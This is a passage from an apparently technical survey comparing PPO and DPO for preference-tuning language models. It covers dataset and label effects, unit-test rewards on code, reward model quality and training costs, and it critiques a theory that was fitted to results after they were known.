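Ivison and colleagues found that, with the number of comparisons fixed at 60,908, changing the dataset changed DPO's average score by up to 4.3 points and PPO's by up to 4.9, while switching between the two methods changed the average by at most 1.2. They also trained models with DPO on 14 datasets of different sizes, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

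More data did not reliably help. Training on the 9,270 comparisons in HelpSteer gave an average score of 58.0, while training on the 158,530 in HH gave 58.1. The judgments seemed to matter more than the quality of the responses. With subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the average was 57.3 for responses from strong models, 58.1 for middling models and 57.5 for weak models.

How preference labels are made can matter as much as the choice between PPO and DPO. UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred responses by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain of 0.7 points, which equals PPO's average lead over DPO.

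Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found a similar effect with newer models. They ran DPO on five datasets with the same training settings. The average score over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.0 to 59.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The datasets differed in size and subject as well as in label quality.

Djuhera and colleagues also had an independent reward model score every pair. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time. The mismatches could come from errors in the labels or in the reward model. However, a mixture selected partly by these scores was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. The study did not include PPO, so it measures the effect of data but cannot rank the two methods.

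### When a program checks the answer

Xu and colleagues found the largest differences on programming problems, where PPO needed no learned reward model. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every unit test and 0 otherwise. The tests may be incomplete, but there is no first-stage estimate of preferences that could be wrong.

They used Code Llama models. For DPO-Iter, they sampled five programs per problem and labelled them with the tests. The table shows the percentage of introductory and competition-level problems that each model solved within five attempts in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

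| Model | Level | Supervised only | DPO-Iter | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO helped the large model but not the small one, and DPO-Iter helped neither. Tuning mattered much more here than in dialogue. Without the three changes, PPO reduced the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%.

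On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of problems and the supervised model 15.2%, with each allowed to write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and often wrote meaningless code. This failure is consistent with DPO's lack of control over responses outside the dataset, though other faults in training could also have caused it.

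These results do not show which method makes better use of human preferences, because PPO received new test results throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO had only the fixed set. The scores are also weak evidence about the optimal policy under either objective. With a reward of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing a correct program by $e^{100}$. If the reference policy solved a problem once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy would solve it almost every time. PPO's 9.1% on competition problems therefore reflects how well it searches for correct programs and generalises to new problems.

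### What each contest can test

| Contest | Reward model fitted to the same comparisons? | Larger than the policy? | On-policy samples? | Equal tuning? | Judge | Relevant predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | Yes; another PPO version used the true reward | No | PPO only | Both tuned; extra work on PPO | True reward | 4, but PPO missed its optimum |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Yes | Not given with the results | PPO only | DPO barely tuned | GPT-4 and people | 1, loosely |
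| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Yes | Not stated | PPO; DPO-Iter in rounds | More work on PPO | Reward model, GPT-4 and people | 1, loosely; 5 |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Not in the main results | Not stated | PPO; DPO-Iter in rounds | More work on PPO | Two scoring models | 3 and 4, loosely |
| Xu and colleagues, code | No reward model | Does not apply | PPO; DPO-Iter from its starting model | More work on PPO | Unit tests | None on learned rewards |
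| Ivison and colleagues, five datasets | Yes | No | PPO only | Pilot searches for both | Benchmarks, some using GPT-4 | 1 |
| Ivison and colleagues, four reward models | Two of the four | Two of the four | PPO only | $\beta$ adjusted for larger models | Benchmarks, some using GPT-4 | 3 and 4 |

None of these experiments tests prediction 6, because none includes an orthogonal correction. Testing prediction 2 requires varying only the number of preference comparisons. Xu and colleagues came closest with a test on one part of HH, in which PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from about 0.61 to 0.544. However, the smaller dataset also covered a narrower range of preferences.

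The choice of judge can favour one method or one stopping point. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval 2, one of Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks. When they trained PPO for three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but accuracy on grade-school maths peaked after one pass and the ability to follow checkable instructions after half a pass. A study with GPT-4 as its only judge would have missed both declines.

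### Calling a reward model weak after the fact

Shi and colleagues cite all three papers as support for their theory, in which the two-stage pipeline does better with a good reward model and a limited policy, and DPO does better in the opposite case. They describe Ivison and colleagues' reward model as good, Xu and colleagues' reward signal as perfect, and Rafailov and colleagues' reward model as "relatively weak". They attached these labels after the results were known. If the reward model's strength is inferred from whether PPO or DPO won, no result could count against the theory.

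Shi and colleagues' labels of "weak" and "perfect" for the rewards also have problems. They call Rafailov and colleagues' reward model weak because it started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes through the data. But the policy used the same network, and DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward. Three passes is also more than the single pass Ivison and colleagues used to train their reward models. For a perfect reward, Shi and colleagues cite the SafeRLHF results, which relied on a learned reward model. The programming experiments were the ones with a nearly perfect signal.

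Two of these comparisons gave PPO an exact reward by design, and PPO won on code but lost on film reviews. Under the theorem, the two-stage pipeline cannot lose when the reward is exact, provided that optimisation is also exact. The film-review result is compatible with the theorem and shows that an optimiser's shortcomings can outweigh this theoretical advantage.

A better test would measure the reward model's quality before training any policy. Ivison and colleagues did this for four reward models, which had either 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of about 260,000 comparisons. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly. The best-of-16 average covers fewer benchmarks than the PPO average, so the two averages are not on the same scale.

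| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. The larger reward model raised PPO's average by 0.6 points with UltraFeedback and 0.2 with the mixture, but the mixture's broader data lowered the average at both model sizes. The reward model with the best RewardBench score gave the worst policy. This may be because the test pairs differ from the responses PPO produces, or because PPO did not make full use of the better scores.

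PPO beat DPO's 61.0 with all four reward models, including the one that scored lowest on both tests, which counts against the explanation that PPO won because its reward model was especially good. But the experiment cannot show whether DPO would beat PPO with a truly poor reward model, because none of the four was smaller than the policy or trained on fewer comparisons. In their GPT-2-large experiment, Shi and colleagues set the strength of both models in advance and found the predicted reversal, although DPO had access to the true reward.

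When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty by reducing $\beta$, overall performance fell sharply with the 13B reward model but less with the 70B one. This supports prediction 3 and agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

### Later comparisons and developers' choices

Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described in earlier sections compare a new method with PPO or DPO, and few compare PPO and DPO directly. The DRPO experiments on HH provide indirect evidence suggesting that DPO did at least as well as PPO there, since the Bradley–Terry version of DRPO narrowly beat PPO but only matched DPO.

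Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, compared DPO with a different second stage for the pipeline. Their method scores a fixed list of responses with a reward model, raises the target probabilities of those that score well, and trains the policy to match the targets. They trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on UltraFeedback. Averaged over three seeds, the policy ranked the preferred response higher in 56.0% of new pairs with their method and 52.4% with DPO. Both results are close to chance, and they did not evaluate any text the policies wrote. They say a fairer test would compare their method with PPO using the same reward model, which they had not yet done.

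Developers have chosen both methods. In early 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with a reward model and PPO, while DPO models often led academic benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as open models trained with DPO, and attribute the method's popularity to its ease of use. Djuhera and colleagues cite its efficiency and simplicity, and add that several datasets of preference pairs are freely available.

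Ivison and colleagues report that training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took nine hours with DPO. With PPO, training the reward model took about ten hours and training the policy took another three days, more than 95% of which was spent generating responses. A developer could reasonably choose DPO to save this time, even while expecting PPO to score a point higher.

The pipeline can also use prompts without human comparisons, which is another practical advantage. When Ivison and colleagues trained PPO on grade-school maths questions with a 70B reward model, accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose from 46% to 62%. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, maths prompts worked less well than ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because the reward model could not judge unfamiliar questions. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the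 overall average either. Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model and good synthetic comparisons, or a 13B reward model if computation is limited.
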